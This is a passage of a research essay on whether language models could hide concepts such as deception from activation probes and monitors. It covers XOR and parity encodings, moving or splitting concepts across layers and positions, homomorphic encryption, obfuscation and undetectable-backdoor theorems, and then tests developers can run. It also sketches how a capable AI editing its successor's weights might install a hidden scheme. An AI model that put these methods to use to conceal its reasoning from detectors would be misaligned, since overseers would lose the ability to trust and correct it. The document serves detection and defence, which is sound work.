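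Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, exploit the same gap. If the four clusters lie in the four quadrants of a plane, a linear layer can compute one score per quadrant, and picking the largest score identifies the cluster. A second linear model can then read the concept from that choice. They tested this on short biographies processed by the language model BERT, after using a linear method to remove gender from the activations. Ordinary linear models did at most 2% better than always guessing the more common gender. When one linear model chose among four to eight labels and a second predicted gender from that choice, the pair recovered gender almost perfectly.

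A reader that can multiply the two numbers recovers c exactly:

c = r + s − 2rs

For (1, 1) this gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, and for (1, 0) it gives 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. A logistic probe that also receives the product rs can bring its loss arbitrarily close to zero by scaling up its weights, so the usable information for this larger class of probes is the full bit. The network can also compute c with two ReLU units, each of which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, because ReLU(r + s) − 2·ReLU(r + s − 1) equals c for all four pairs. An MLP in the next layer could decode the concept this way and use it.

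### Parity over more numbers

A network could spread c over n numbers instead of two. The first n − 1 are random bits, and the last is chosen so that the total number of ones is odd for a lie and even for an honest reply. All n numbers together determine c, but any n − 1 of them carry no information about it.

The class means again coincide, so the best logistic probe is still a constant. For even n, every direction has an AUROC of 0.5, for the same reason as before. This isn't quite true for odd n, because flipping every bit then turns a lie into an honest reply. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the general point that equal means don't force every linear score to an AUROC of 0.5. With n = 3 and a probe that counts ones, the lies score 1, 1, 1 and 3 and the honest replies score 0, 2, 2 and 2. Both classes average 1.5, but a lie outscores an honest reply in only 7 of the 16 pairs. Reversing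 the probe gives an AUROC of 9/16, or about 0.56, the highest any direction can reach.

The highest accuracy a linear threshold can reach also falls with more numbers, from 75% for two to 69% for four, 62% for ten and 54% for a hundred.

Giving a probe products of the numbers helps only if they include the product of all n. Any product of fewer than n has the same average for lies as for honest replies, so the rule in *LEACE* still applies to a probe that receives all of those shorter products as extra inputs. For any degree limit, the polynomial probes in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* cannot detect a parity over one more number than the limit. Raising the limit rapidly increases the number of products to compute. An activation with 4,096 entries has about 8.4 million pairwise products and 11 billion three-way products.

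An MLP reader can avoid this problem in principle, since one hidden layer of n ReLU units can compute the parity of n bits. But usable information measures what the best reader in a class can extract, and as Hewitt and colleagues note, it doesn't account for how many examples are needed to find that reader. Parity is a standard example of a function that is easy to write down but hard to learn from examples, particularly when nobody knows which inputs matter.

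Noise also makes long parities less reliable for the network that uses them. If noise flips each stored bit 5% of the time, the network recovers c correctly 90.5% of the time from two numbers, but only 67% of the time from ten. A network that needs the concept for its task therefore does better with a short encoding.

### Other layers and other positions

A detector is limited by which layer it reads as well as by what it can compute. Suppose layer 10 stores the pair (r, s). At layer 11, an MLP decodes c and adds it to the residual stream along a new direction. At layer 14, after other components have used c, another MLP cancels it by adding the opposite vector. A linear probe can read c perfectly at layer 12 but not at all at layer 10 or layer 20. In a toy network from 2026, a linear probe at one layer could barely read a variable that the network still needed (AUROC 0.62), and the variable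 became easy to read again in later layers.

Splitting the pair across token positions hides more. If r is in the activation at one position and s is in the activation at another, each activation is independent of c, so even a reader with unlimited computation would learn nothing about c from either one alone. Attention can later copy both numbers to a third position, where an MLP combines them. A reader with access to both positions would need only the one multiplication to recover c.

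A concept is also easier to read from some layers of an ordinary network than from others. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects studies in which linear probes for sentiment, political perspective, truthfulness and refusal worked best in the middle layers. In one 28-layer model, the best layer was the 15th.

A decline across layers can be misleading, however. Hewitt and colleagues probed the language model RoBERTa for parts of speech, and the usable information seemed to fade in the later layers. They then gave the probe the original word embedding as well, so it needed the activation only for information the embedding lacked. Measured this way, the information persisted into much deeper layers. The later layers had mostly lost information available from the word alone, such as that "the" is an article, and had kept information that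 depended on context.

Readability also changes from one token to the next. Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had models work through nested true-or-false expressions one step at a time. For each intermediate result, they measured how many random dimensions of the activations were needed to separate "true" cases from "false" ones with a flat boundary. In the 8-billion-parameter model Ministral 3, separability rose sharply just before the model wrote a result, fell right after, and rose again, less strongly, when a later step needed that result. They saw the same pattern in two other models and in a task about whether applicants met a set of criteria.

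The researchers suggest that compressing a finished result frees room in the residual stream for the next one. Trained linear probes stayed accurate long after the peak, so the result hadn't disappeared. The experiment shows a concept becoming less prominent between uses, which is a milder change than re-encoding but could still affect a detector with a fixed threshold.

### Non-linear features in ordinary networks

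The best-known natural case of an XOR came from Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained only on lists of legal moves in Othello, a game in which players place and flip black and white discs. The first researchers to study it found that non-linear probes could recover the board from its activations but linear probes could not, and concluded that it stored the board non-linearly.

Linear probes that classified each square as black, white or empty never got above 75% accuracy, which is roughly what a probe would score if it classified empty squares correctly and the others at random. Non-linear probes reached almost 99% with the same labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, instead used linear probes to classify each square as mine, yours or empty, from the point of view of the player about to move, and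 these reached 99.6%. The players alternate, so "mine" means black on one move and white on the next. A disc's colour is thus the XOR of whether it is "mine" and whose turn it is.

The network also used this linear representation to predict moves. When the researchers added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations to flip a disc, the predicted moves had an average of 0.10 errors measured against the altered board, compared with 2.72 without the change. A linear probe can therefore fail completely on a network that has no incentive to hide anything, because the developers' labels don't match the variable the network tracks. A deception probe could fail in the same way if, for example, a model tracked whether a statement agreed with the user's beliefs but the labels recorded whether it was true.

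Other concepts don't lie along a single direction under any labelling that researchers have tried. Lee and colleagues list circles for days of the week and months of the year, spirals for numbers in addition problems, and concentric rings for token positions in a recurrent network, an older design that reads text one step at a time. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studies how a language model decides where to break a line of text. The model represents its running character count on a curve that winds through several dimensions, and it uses that curve in its computation. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) finds star positions represented on a sphere. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) concludes that purely linear descriptions are often inadequate for a model's estimates of uncertain quantities, although its experiments cover only numerical settings.

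A linear probe can sometimes detect information stored in a curved feature. If the months lie on a circle, a straight line can separate December to February from the rest, so a linear probe can detect winter. It could not use the circle to pick out the months with 31 days, because they are scattered around it. Concentric rings are even harder to separate because they share a centre. The class means therefore coincide, and the best logistic probe is a constant, as in the XOR example. A reader that squares the entries and adds them up can separate the rings by radius.

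These examples are mostly about numbers, dates and positions, and deception may be nothing like them. In *PoolBench*, Agarwal (2026) compared linear probes with small MLP probes on 17 properties of text, such as academic tone and toxicity, in three open models. She counted a property as non-linear if the MLP's AUROC was at least 0.03 higher. Six properties met this test in Llama and Gemma, including toxicity, deference and frustration, and five met it in Mistral. The count is probably too high, because the paper also reports that the MLP did worse than the linear probe on two of the six, legal formality and the frequency of negation. For several grammatical properties, such as the expression of contrast, both kinds of probe performed close to chance.

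A more flexible probe introduces its own errors. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studies vectors that make a model perform a task, such as naming an object's colour, when researchers add them to its activations. In ten combinations of model and task, the vector worked but the model's output layer couldn't read the answer when applied to activations from earlier layers. An MLP probe recovered the answer in five of the ten. A trained linear probe can find directions that the output layer doesn't read, so the answers may have been stored linearly in a different direction rather than in a non-linear form.

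The same MLP probe seemed to read object colours in all six models, with the right answer among its top ten guesses 82% to 88% of the time. But it scored 88% to 99% on a control task designed to show what the probe could learn by itself. Without that control, the researchers would have concluded that the models encoded the colours, when the probe may have learned them itself.

### The case for linear storage

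Most of the concepts that matter for detectors have so far turned out to be linearly readable. Lee and colleagues' table of linear findings includes truthfulness, honesty, refusal, sycophancy and deception. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) looked for signs that an AI agent had read a document containing planted instructions. Linear probes had an average AUROC of 0.964 across four layers, and their worst layer (0.948) matched the best layer of a plain MLP (0.947). An MLP can imitate a linear probe, so its lower score comes from training, which used the same short schedule for both, and not from having less usable information. Still, the MLP's extra flexibility did not improve detection.

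The transformer's design gives some reason to expect networks to store concepts along directions. Attention layers and MLPs both begin by multiplying the normalised residual stream by a matrix, and the output layer does the same to score possible next words. They can all read a concept directly if it lies along a direction, but a concept stored as an XOR has to be decoded first. Networks also don't need more complicated codes to save space. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that if only a few features are active at a time, a layer can hold exponentially more features than it has neurons, and later layers can still read each one linearly.

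Lee and colleagues point out that the formal results on why training favours linear structure apply only to the last layer, while experiments find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network, and nobody has yet explained why.

Networks may undo the XOR scheme by themselves. *Compressed Computation* (2025) discusses an observation by Samuel Marks that linear probes can often read the XOR of two unrelated features from a language model. The features could be, for instance, whether a statement starts with "Alice" and whether it contains "not". If a network stored r and c XOR r, later layers might contain a direction for the XOR of those two, which is c.

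It is uncertain how general this is. In the discussion under Marks's post, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, one reader tried a similar test on another model and got no more than 75%, which a probe can score without any XOR direction. Another suggested that such directions are a by-product of crowding, and that a probe can pick them up if the network computes one feature slightly differently when the other is present. In the toy model of *Compressed Computation*, reading the XOR took weights about 2.4 times as large overall as reading a single feature. Developers usually penalise large weights when training probes, so an ordinary probe could miss a signal this faint.

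The circles and rings show that networks don't store every concept linearly, and knowing that they store some concepts linearly isn't enough to justify trusting a particular probe. Lee and colleagues argue that a testable claim has to name the model, the layer, the concept and the data. The choice of concept can matter a lot. In one study they cover, researchers found a linear map from countries to their capitals in two language models, but found no such map from companies to their chief executives. Country-capital pairs are common in training text, while company-executive pairs are rare.

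## Whether a network could encrypt what it computes

Re-encoding stops some kinds of reader from recovering a concept, but others still can. Encryption would stop every reader that finishes in a feasible time, including programs nobody has invented yet. Cryptographers usually call a computation feasible if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the key's length. Trying every key is infeasible because each extra bit doubles the number of keys. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a machine that tried a billion billion per second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all.

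The XOR code from the previous section stores a random bit r and the bit s = c XOR r, where c records whether a reply is a lie. This means s is c encrypted with a one-time pad, a cipher that no amount of computation can break without the key, which here is r. The pair is easy to read only because the network stores r alongside s. If the network discarded r, neither a reader nor the network itself could recover c from s.

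### The network has to read its own code

Here, a model knows a fact only if its computation uses that fact. Suppose layer 10 stores a fact c in encrypted form and layer 20 decrypts it to help choose the next word. If layer 20 writes the decrypted c to the residual stream, a probe trained there can find it. Layer 20 might instead decrypt c inside its MLP and pass on only the preferred word, so that the decrypted c never reaches the residual stream. But an auditor with full access can also record the activations inside the MLP.

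The auditor also has the key. A network computes its activations from its weights and its input, so if it can decrypt c, they must contain whatever it needs to do so. The auditor doesn't have to recognise the key. If some part of the network computes c from an activation h, a copy of that part is a reader that extracts c from h, and running it takes no more compute than running the network. The usable information about c therefore can't be zero for any class of readers that includes the network's own layers.

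Finding the right part among billions of weights may still be hard. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues describe an easy case in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), in which a model behaves differently when its input contains a password. The password is written into the model's description, so anyone who reads the description learns it.

Login systems avoid this weakness by storing the output of a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The system applies the function to whatever a user types and compares the result with the stored value. A network could do the same, so an auditor might see that it checks for a password without being able to work out the password. Once someone enters the password, though, the result of the check appears in the activations.

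These arguments might not apply to a network that never decrypts c, or to one that scrambles its decryption program so that an observer can't interpret the intermediate values. Cryptographers have studied both ideas.

### Computing on encrypted values

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In a toy version, the owner of two numbers hides 3 by adding a secret 40 and hides 5 by adding a secret 71. A helper who sees only 43 and 76 adds them to get 119. The owner subtracts both secrets and gets 8, the correct sum. Fully homomorphic schemes also allow multiplication, and the two operations together are enough to approximate a whole neural network.

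Researchers have already run language models this way to protect users' privacy. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026), Fan, Chen and colleagues describe a system in which the user encrypts a prompt and keeps the key. The server holds the model's weights unencrypted and runs all 32 layers on the encrypted prompt, then returns an encrypted result for the user to decrypt. The server can record every activation, as a deception detector would, but the activations are encrypted. If the lattice problem underlying the encryption is as hard as cryptographers believe, no feasible probe on the server could extract any information about the prompt from them.

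This protection takes a lot of computation. The encryption scheme supports only addition, multiplication and moving numbers around, so the system has to replace operations such as softmax and normalisation with polynomials or repeated arithmetic. Each multiplication also reduces how many more an encrypted number can go through, and restoring that capacity is slow. In September 2026, Fan and colleagues needed 366.4 seconds to process 128 tokens with Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100 chip. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight for a prompt with the same number of encrypted tokens.

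Neither figure comes with an unencrypted comparison, but a rough estimate is possible. The model's weights take up about 16 GB at 16 bits each, and an H100 can read that much from memory in about 5 milliseconds, which is close to the minimum time for an unencrypted pass. Encryption therefore makes the computation up to about 20,000 times slower. A network that encrypted its own computation would have to fit this extra work into its existing layers, although it might encrypt only a small part of what it computes.

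Homomorphic encryption also leaves the network's output encrypted, so something has to decrypt the model's choice of words before it can reply in ordinary English. The network could decrypt only that choice and never c, but in a standard scheme the same key decrypts both. An auditor who found the key in the weights could therefore decrypt c. Homomorphic encryption alone protects c only if the key stays outside the network, for example with an accomplice who receives the encrypted output.

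### Hiding a key inside a program

Program obfuscation could in principle let a network carry its own key. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it gives the same outputs but is hard to understand. Ideally, the rewritten code would reveal nothing that one couldn't learn by running it. Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no method can achieve this for every program. According to the history in *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026), indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) is the workable form that survived this result.

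The definition of iO compares two programs of the same size that give the same output on every input, such as one that computes (x + 1)² and one that computes x² + 2x + 1. After obfuscation, no efficient algorithm can tell which of the two it has been given.

For latent knowledge, consider two programs of equal size that always give the same replies, where only the first works out whether a statement is true in order to reply. No feasible auditor could tell their obfuscated versions apart. But if no program like the second exists, because replies like these can't be produced at that size without working out the truth, iO doesn't guarantee hiding that the first program does so.

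Jain, Lin and Sahai showed in 2021 how to build iO from well-studied assumptions, but the overhead is still enormous. For an early family of schemes, the size of the obfuscated program grew roughly as s^10.92, where s is the size of the original, and later improvements reduced this to s^5. For a program with 1,000 gates, s^5 is 10^15, before counting constant factors.

Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) estimate in *Diamond iO* that they made one slow step of a recent approach at least 2¹¹⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁵) times faster. Their June 2026 revision still describes iO as far from practical, because another step now takes nearly all the time. That month, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin wrote that schemes with conservative settings have expected running times longer than the lifetime of the universe (quoted in Unchained's *Vitalik Buterin calls obfuscation the final boss of cryptography*).

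The near-term goals are correspondingly small. The 2026 roadmap for *Machina iO*, PSE's project to make iO practical, scheduled the first obfuscation of a program with at least 64 bits of input for the third quarter. By comparison, a single activation with 4,096 16-bit entries has 65,536 bits.

### What the undetectable-backdoor theorems prove

The best-known theorems about hiding something in a neural network concern backdoors, planted behaviours that a secret key activates. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a key that it can use to alter any application slightly so that the classifier approves it. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell this classifier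 from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing.

Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem for query access covers auditors who can submit inputs and see outputs but can't look inside the network. If one-way functions exist, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that these auditors can't detect, whatever the training procedure. The theorem also guarantees that even an auditor who has the weights can't feasibly find an input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. That auditor may well notice the backdoor's machinery, however, because the researchers didn't try to disguise it.

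Their theorem for full access says the backdoor is undetectable even to an auditor who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a much narrower group of networks, called random Fourier feature models, which pass the input through one layer of random weights and train only the layer after it. The proof assumes that it is hard to solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A similar result for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units assumes that sparse PCA is hard. Sparse PCA is the problem of detecting a faint pattern that involves only a few coordinates of otherwise random data. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the lattice-based version with ordinary numerical software in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, and their statistical tests found no difference from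 clean models.

Goldwasser and colleagues doubted that a simple use of iO would make backdoors in other networks undetectable to an auditor with full access. Kalavasis and colleagues got such a result by assuming that honest developers also obfuscate their models before releasing them, perhaps to protect trade secrets. If one-way functions and iO exist, an auditor with full access can't tell an obfuscated honest network from an obfuscated backdoored one. The theorem allows any training method before obfuscation, but it doesn't cover the case where an auditor expects an unobfuscated network and receives an obfuscated one. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical.

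In 2026, several groups extended full-access results to deeper networks without iO. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proved the strongest guarantee, for networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be a random matrix that compresses the input and never changes during training, the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range. Developers ordinarily train a language model's first layer along with the rest, which violates the first condition.

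The backdoor in this theorem lets the trainer alter any input in a way that should change the network's output but barely does. The backdoored and honest networks have nearly the same probability distribution over their weights, so even a detector with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart. If the first layer compresses n numbers to m, the difference between the distributions is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. Compressing 10,000 numbers to 100 gives a bound of about 0.1.

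An auditor with unlimited computing power could find such pairs of inputs by exhaustive search, but would find them in an honestly trained network too, because every network of this kind contains them. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can find them efficiently without the key. The malicious trainer's advantage is having that key to a network that otherwise looks normal. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the earlier random-feature backdoor gives its owner no such advantage, since someone without the key can efficiently produce stronger manipulated inputs.

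Results for the image classifiers people use in practice are less settled. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, prove that backdoors in pre-trained classifiers are undetectable if sparse PCA is computationally hard, but they compare the backdoored network with a copy of the original that has random noise added to its weights. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that ordinary training wouldn't produce such a copy. They conjecture, but don't prove, that their own backdoors in modern image networks are undetectable.

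### A planted behaviour is different from knowledge in use

All of these theorems show that a planted behaviour can be hidden from an auditor who compares whole models. They don't show that a network can represent a fact about its current input and keep that fact unreadable in its activations. A backdoored classifier processing an ordinary loan application need not represent anything that a clean one doesn't. The theorems also don't guarantee that its activations look normal when an application triggers the backdoor.

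Undetectability also rules out much of what would count as latent knowledge. If an auditor can't tell two models apart by querying them, their outputs must match on nearly all ordinary inputs. An auditor could tell the gender-secret model that Cooney and colleagues trained from its original version, because its French translations reveal the secret. A backdoor can stay dormant until someone activates it, but a model that regularly acts on a fact leaves evidence in its behaviour.

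A developer may also be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that runs the classifier on several copies of an input, each with random noise added, and averages the outputs. The method works if the noise is much larger than the change that activates the backdoor. A malicious trainer who knows the noise level can design the backdoor to use a larger change, and too much noise makes the classifier useless on ordinary inputs.

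### Judging one input at run time

An auditor who searches a model in advance has to find a rare behaviour without knowing what triggers it. A monitor at run time has an easier task, because it has the input that matters and only needs to decide whether the model is treating it abnormally. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies the monitor's task as a game between an attacker and a defender.

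The attacker first picks a function f and a distribution of inputs. The game then draws a random input x* from that distribution as the trigger. The attacker builds a second function f* that gives a different answer from f on x* but differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with a 50% chance, and has to say which, given the function's full description. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it could make the two cases look identical.

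With unlimited computing power, the defender can win by learning a new function from examples. Suppose the attacker may change the function's output on one input in a million, and the functions come from a class with VC dimension 1,000, meaning that the class can label at most 1,000 inputs in every possible way. The defender labels about 200,000 random inputs with the function it received, learns a new function from them, and checks whether the two functions agree on the input in question. The sample has at most a 20% chance of containing an input on which f and f* differ, and the new function is wrong on at most 0.5% of inputs. By repeating this with fresh samples and taking a majority vote, the defender can be right about 98.5% of the time.

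The same approach works in feasible time if the class is efficiently learnable, that is, if a fast algorithm can learn any function in it from random labelled examples. Some classes allow a faster defence that doesn't involve learning. Decision trees are one example. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches an answer, called a leaf. When inputs are uniformly random, the defender can count how many tests the tree applied.

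Suppose each tree has at most 1,000 leaves and the attacker may change at most one input in a trillion. Then x* must be at least 20 questions deep in f or f*. Otherwise the two trees would disagree on too many inputs. At most 0.1% of random inputs go that deep in f, so an input that does is probably the trigger. Christiano and colleagues call this defence mechanistic because it depends on how the function reached its answer.

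However, they also prove that if one-way functions and iO exist, and the functions can be any circuits of feasible size, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing. Of the theorems covered here, this is the closest to encrypted computation, because the defender has the whole program and the triggered input and can inspect every intermediate value, yet can't tell whether the program is making an exception for that input. But the program hides only one changed answer, whereas a fact it used across many tasks would affect far more of its outputs.

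A detector can also miss an abnormal computation that involves no cryptography. Christiano and colleagues give an example by Thomas Read of two logical formulas that differ on just one input. A monitor might look for that input by checking whether any gate (a basic operation in the formula) receives an unusual combination of values. In the altered formula, every gate receives every combination at least an eighth of the time on random inputs, so no gate looks unusual on the input where the formulas differ. Rewriting the formula in a simpler equivalent form makes the exception obvious.

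### Whether training would find such a scheme

Even if a theorem proves that a hidden computation exists, training may not produce it. Gradient descent, the standard training method, makes small changes to the weights that reduce the loss. Small changes toward a working encryption scheme would do little to reduce the loss, because a partly correct key is usually no better than a wrong one.

The parity code from the previous section shows the problem. Suppose a network stores 1,000 random bits, and c is the parity of a particular 20 of them. Knowing 19 of those 20 bits reveals nothing about c, so training gets no signal from a nearly correct choice of bits. There are about 3.4 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 bits from 1,000.

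The gradient signal is correspondingly weak. If the labels are +1 and −1 and the network is trained with squared error, the labels affect each weight's gradient only through the average, over inputs, of the label times the derivative of the network's output with respect to that weight. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. As a result, the derivative's squared correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1. For a typical choice of 20 bits, the correlation is therefore no more than about 1/√(3.4 × 10⁴¹), or 1.7 × 10⁻²¹. Estimating the average from a million examples gives a random error of about 0.001, which is far larger than the signal.

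This argument is much weaker for short codes. With 2 bits out of 1,000, there are only 499,500 choices, and a typical correlation can be as large as 0.0014, which a million examples might reveal. Feedback on intermediate steps also makes long codes easier to learn, because a network can build a long parity by combining two bits at a time. The calculation also assumes that the code is fixed in advance, but a network could use any code that its later layers learn to read, with the layers that write the code and those that read it adjusting together. Gradient descent could plausibly find a mild re-encoding this way, but getting only part of a long code right would still not reduce the loss.

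Bogdanov and colleagues give another reason to doubt that ordinary training would produce encryption. Nearly all cryptographic systems use exact arithmetic in rigid mathematical structures, and small changes can destroy their security. Neural networks trained on noisy data don't easily express such operations. But their theorem complicates this argument, because the random compressing matrix in their networks is a natural part of machine learning and makes certain pairs of inputs infeasible to find. This doesn't stop anyone from reading the activations, however.

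Christiano and colleagues also think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their iO-based construction. They consider it much more plausible that a trained network is obfuscated in an informal sense, meaning only that it is very hard to reverse engineer. Training can only find functions that it is able to learn, but that isn't enough for their theorem linking learning to defence. The theorem needs an algorithm that can learn every function in the class, and successful training on one dataset doesn't provide one. If ordinary training produced the bad behaviour, a defender who trains a fresh model may also end up with the same behaviour.

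### Deliberate design

A person could still design a hidden computation and install it directly, as the malicious company does in the loan example. The cryptographic results assume such a designer. A sufficiently capable AI model could do the same if it could edit a network's weights or control how developers train its successor. It could then design the scheme itself instead of relying on gradient descent to find it.

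The arguments about keys and decoding would still apply to a designer. Hiding a fact that the network uses would take obfuscation or a decoder that is hard to find. The overhead of iO is currently too large for anyone to obfuscate a large part of a language model and still run the network at normal speed. A designer might instead protect a small component with informal obfuscation, which has no proof of security but could still defeat auditors' tools. Auditors might still notice a component they couldn't understand and refuse to approve the model.

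Developers who train a model also have information that the auditor in these theorems lacks. Christiano and colleagues note that access to the whole training process, including the data, may be enough to expose a trigger despite obfuscation. In their construction, a defender with the original key could easily detect the trigger.

When a client hires a company to train a model, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the company prove it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. The client would also have to supply or check the random numbers, because a company that controls them can plant the random-feature backdoor while following the algorithm exactly. Such proofs take considerably more computation than the training itself. They also require the client to specify the training procedure, so they don't help a client who is paying the company for its expertise in choosing one.

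## Tests that tell the cases apart

A frozen probe that has stopped flagging anything can't show whether the concept has shifted, changed form, become encrypted or disappeared from the model. Five tests can narrow this down. Suppose a deception probe caught most of a model's lies before an update and catches none afterwards, and the developer still has both versions.

### Refitting a linear probe

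The easiest test is to train a new linear probe on the updated model's activations, at the layer and token position where the old one failed. The developer needs reliably labeled replies of the kind the old probe missed. In the honesty experiments with Qwen3-14B, new probes did much worse on answers the model gave under pressure than on text like their training data.

If the new probe can tell lies from honest replies in examples it wasn't trained on, the concept is still linearly readable, and a representation shift explains the old probe's failure. *Neural Chameleons* (2025) shows that models can evade probes they had not encountered, but it used probes fitted to ordinary activations, so it does not show that the knowledge became unreadable.

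If the new probe fails, the concept may be re-encoded, encrypted or absent, or the developer may have trained the probe on too few replies. To check the last possibility, the developer can train the same kind of probe on the old model with the same number of replies. If that probe works, a shortage of replies is a less likely explanation.

A refitted probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained 20 copies of Qwen3-8B to each keep one of five words secret, with four copies per word. They then trained linear probes to name a copy's word from its activations, or to recognise the original model. The probes were right at least 98% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing, even when the model was answering questions like "What is 15 times 27?"

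Every copy supplied examples for both training and testing, so a probe could succeed by recognising the copy instead of the word. A deception probe has the same problem if all the lies come from one model and all the honest replies from another. Testing the probe on models kept entirely out of its training data avoids this. Bersia and Gaintseva also tested probes on copies trained in a different style, and report that the probes still worked. This is better evidence, but copies with the same word had learned from similar hints, which may have given them a shared signature.

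### Allowing a more powerful reader

When a linear probe fails, the developer can try a small MLP or another flexible probe on the same activations. Success would suggest that the model has re-encoded the knowledge, as with the XOR code. But a flexible probe may perform a computation that the model never did.

A control task measures one version of this problem. Suppose the replies answer 50 different questions. The developer gives each question a random label, "A" or "B", and trains the same kind of reader to predict the label from the activations, holding out some replies to each question for testing. Because the labels are random, a high score shows how well the reader can memorise questions. Scores of 90% on lies and 85% on random labels are therefore little evidence that the model represents lying, while scores of 80% and 52% are much stronger evidence.

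Random labels don't show whether the reader is combining facts that the model keeps separate. If a network stored the two numbers of the XOR code for unrelated purposes and never combined them, an MLP could still compute the concept. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, which introduces language models that answer questions about activations, gives a more natural example. A model may have encoded several facts about a user without inferring that the user is Irish, and a powerful reader could make that inference itself.

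The reader might also be getting its answer from the text. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this on questions such as which currency a country uses. A version of Llama 3.1 8B they trained to read activations averaged 64%, and so did the ordinary model when it received only the original text and the question. For Ministral 8B, the text-only average was higher, at 68% against 61%. Good results on such questions therefore don't show that a reader has learned anything from the activations beyond what the text contained.

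Failure is hard to interpret too, because training may not find the right decoding rule.

### Searching every layer and position

A concept that is missing from one activation may be in another, so the next test is to train readers at every layer and token position. This requires many more recorded activations but no new labels. If a reader succeeds at another layer or position, the model has probably moved the concept.

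Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, show how much the location can matter. They trained a model to hint at the word "smile" without using it. The model's internal probability for "smile" peaked around layers 30 to 37. In models of this kind, the peaks often fell on predictable tokens such as "a" or "the".

Testing many activations produces false successes. A 32-layer model processing a 100-token reply has 3,200 activations to test. If the test set has 50 lies and 50 honest replies, a reader that guesses at random gets 50% on average, but the best of 3,200 such readers would typically get about 67%. The effect is somewhat smaller in practice because neighbouring activations are similar. The developer should choose the best location on one set of replies and measure its accuracy on another.

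The search can also miss a concept that is split between two positions. Each reader would need to take both parts as input, and 100 tokens form 4,950 pairs at each layer. A model's knowledge may also be missing from its activations on a given prompt. For example, if the model can refuse a question without retrieving the answer, its activations may not represent the answer during the refusal. The search should therefore include prompts that the model can answer well only by using the concept.

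### Intervening on what the reader found

Once a reader has found a concept, the developer can change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. For the model that secretly treats its user as female, the developer could push activations along the direction that separates female from male users and check whether the French *allée* becomes *allé*. If it does, and the rest of the translation stays the same, the model probably uses that direction.

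The developer should also push equally far in random directions, because a large enough push in any direction can disrupt a reply. It also helps to check several kinds of output, because a direction near the last layer might only make the word *allé* more likely, whereas one that represents the user's gender should also change health or clothing advice. If nothing changes, the test is inconclusive, because the model may have a second copy of the information.

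A re-encoded concept may have no single direction to push along. In the XOR code, adding 1 to the second number turns the honest pair (0, 0) into the lie (0, 1), but it turns the honest pair (1, 1) into (1, 2), which isn't part of the code. The developer would instead have to copy both numbers from a lying run into an honest one.

Copying whole activations from one run into another is also useful when no reader works. If the two runs differ only in the concept, and the behaviour changes to match the run the activation came from, then something in that activation carries the concept, even if nobody can decode it. But the copy also transfers any other difference between the runs, so they have to match closely.

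### Running identical text through both models

A detector may stop flagging a model's replies because the model now writes different text. An extreme example is the model that answered a request for a bomb tutorial with a fajita recipe. The developer can distinguish this from a change in the model's internals by running the same replies through the old and new models and comparing the detector's scores token by token.

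Suppose the old model's replies score 2 on average when it writes them, and the new model's replies score −1. The developer runs the old replies through the new model. If they average −1, the change in internals is enough to explain the whole drop. If they average 2, the drop comes from the new text. An average in between means both contributed.

In a version of this test, Bersia and Gaintseva gave their 20 secret-keeping copies the same request for a hint, followed by the same fixed reply, such as "Okay, got it." Linear probes still identified the secret word every time. Because the text was identical, the probes must have relied on differences inside the models, although they may again have detected which copy it was rather than the word itself.

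The test is limited for deception because a model reading another model's lie isn't itself lying. A probe that works on shared text could still fail on the model's own lies.

### What the outcomes mean

The table shows the results a developer should expect if each test works as intended. The last row is a behavioural check, which needs no reader.

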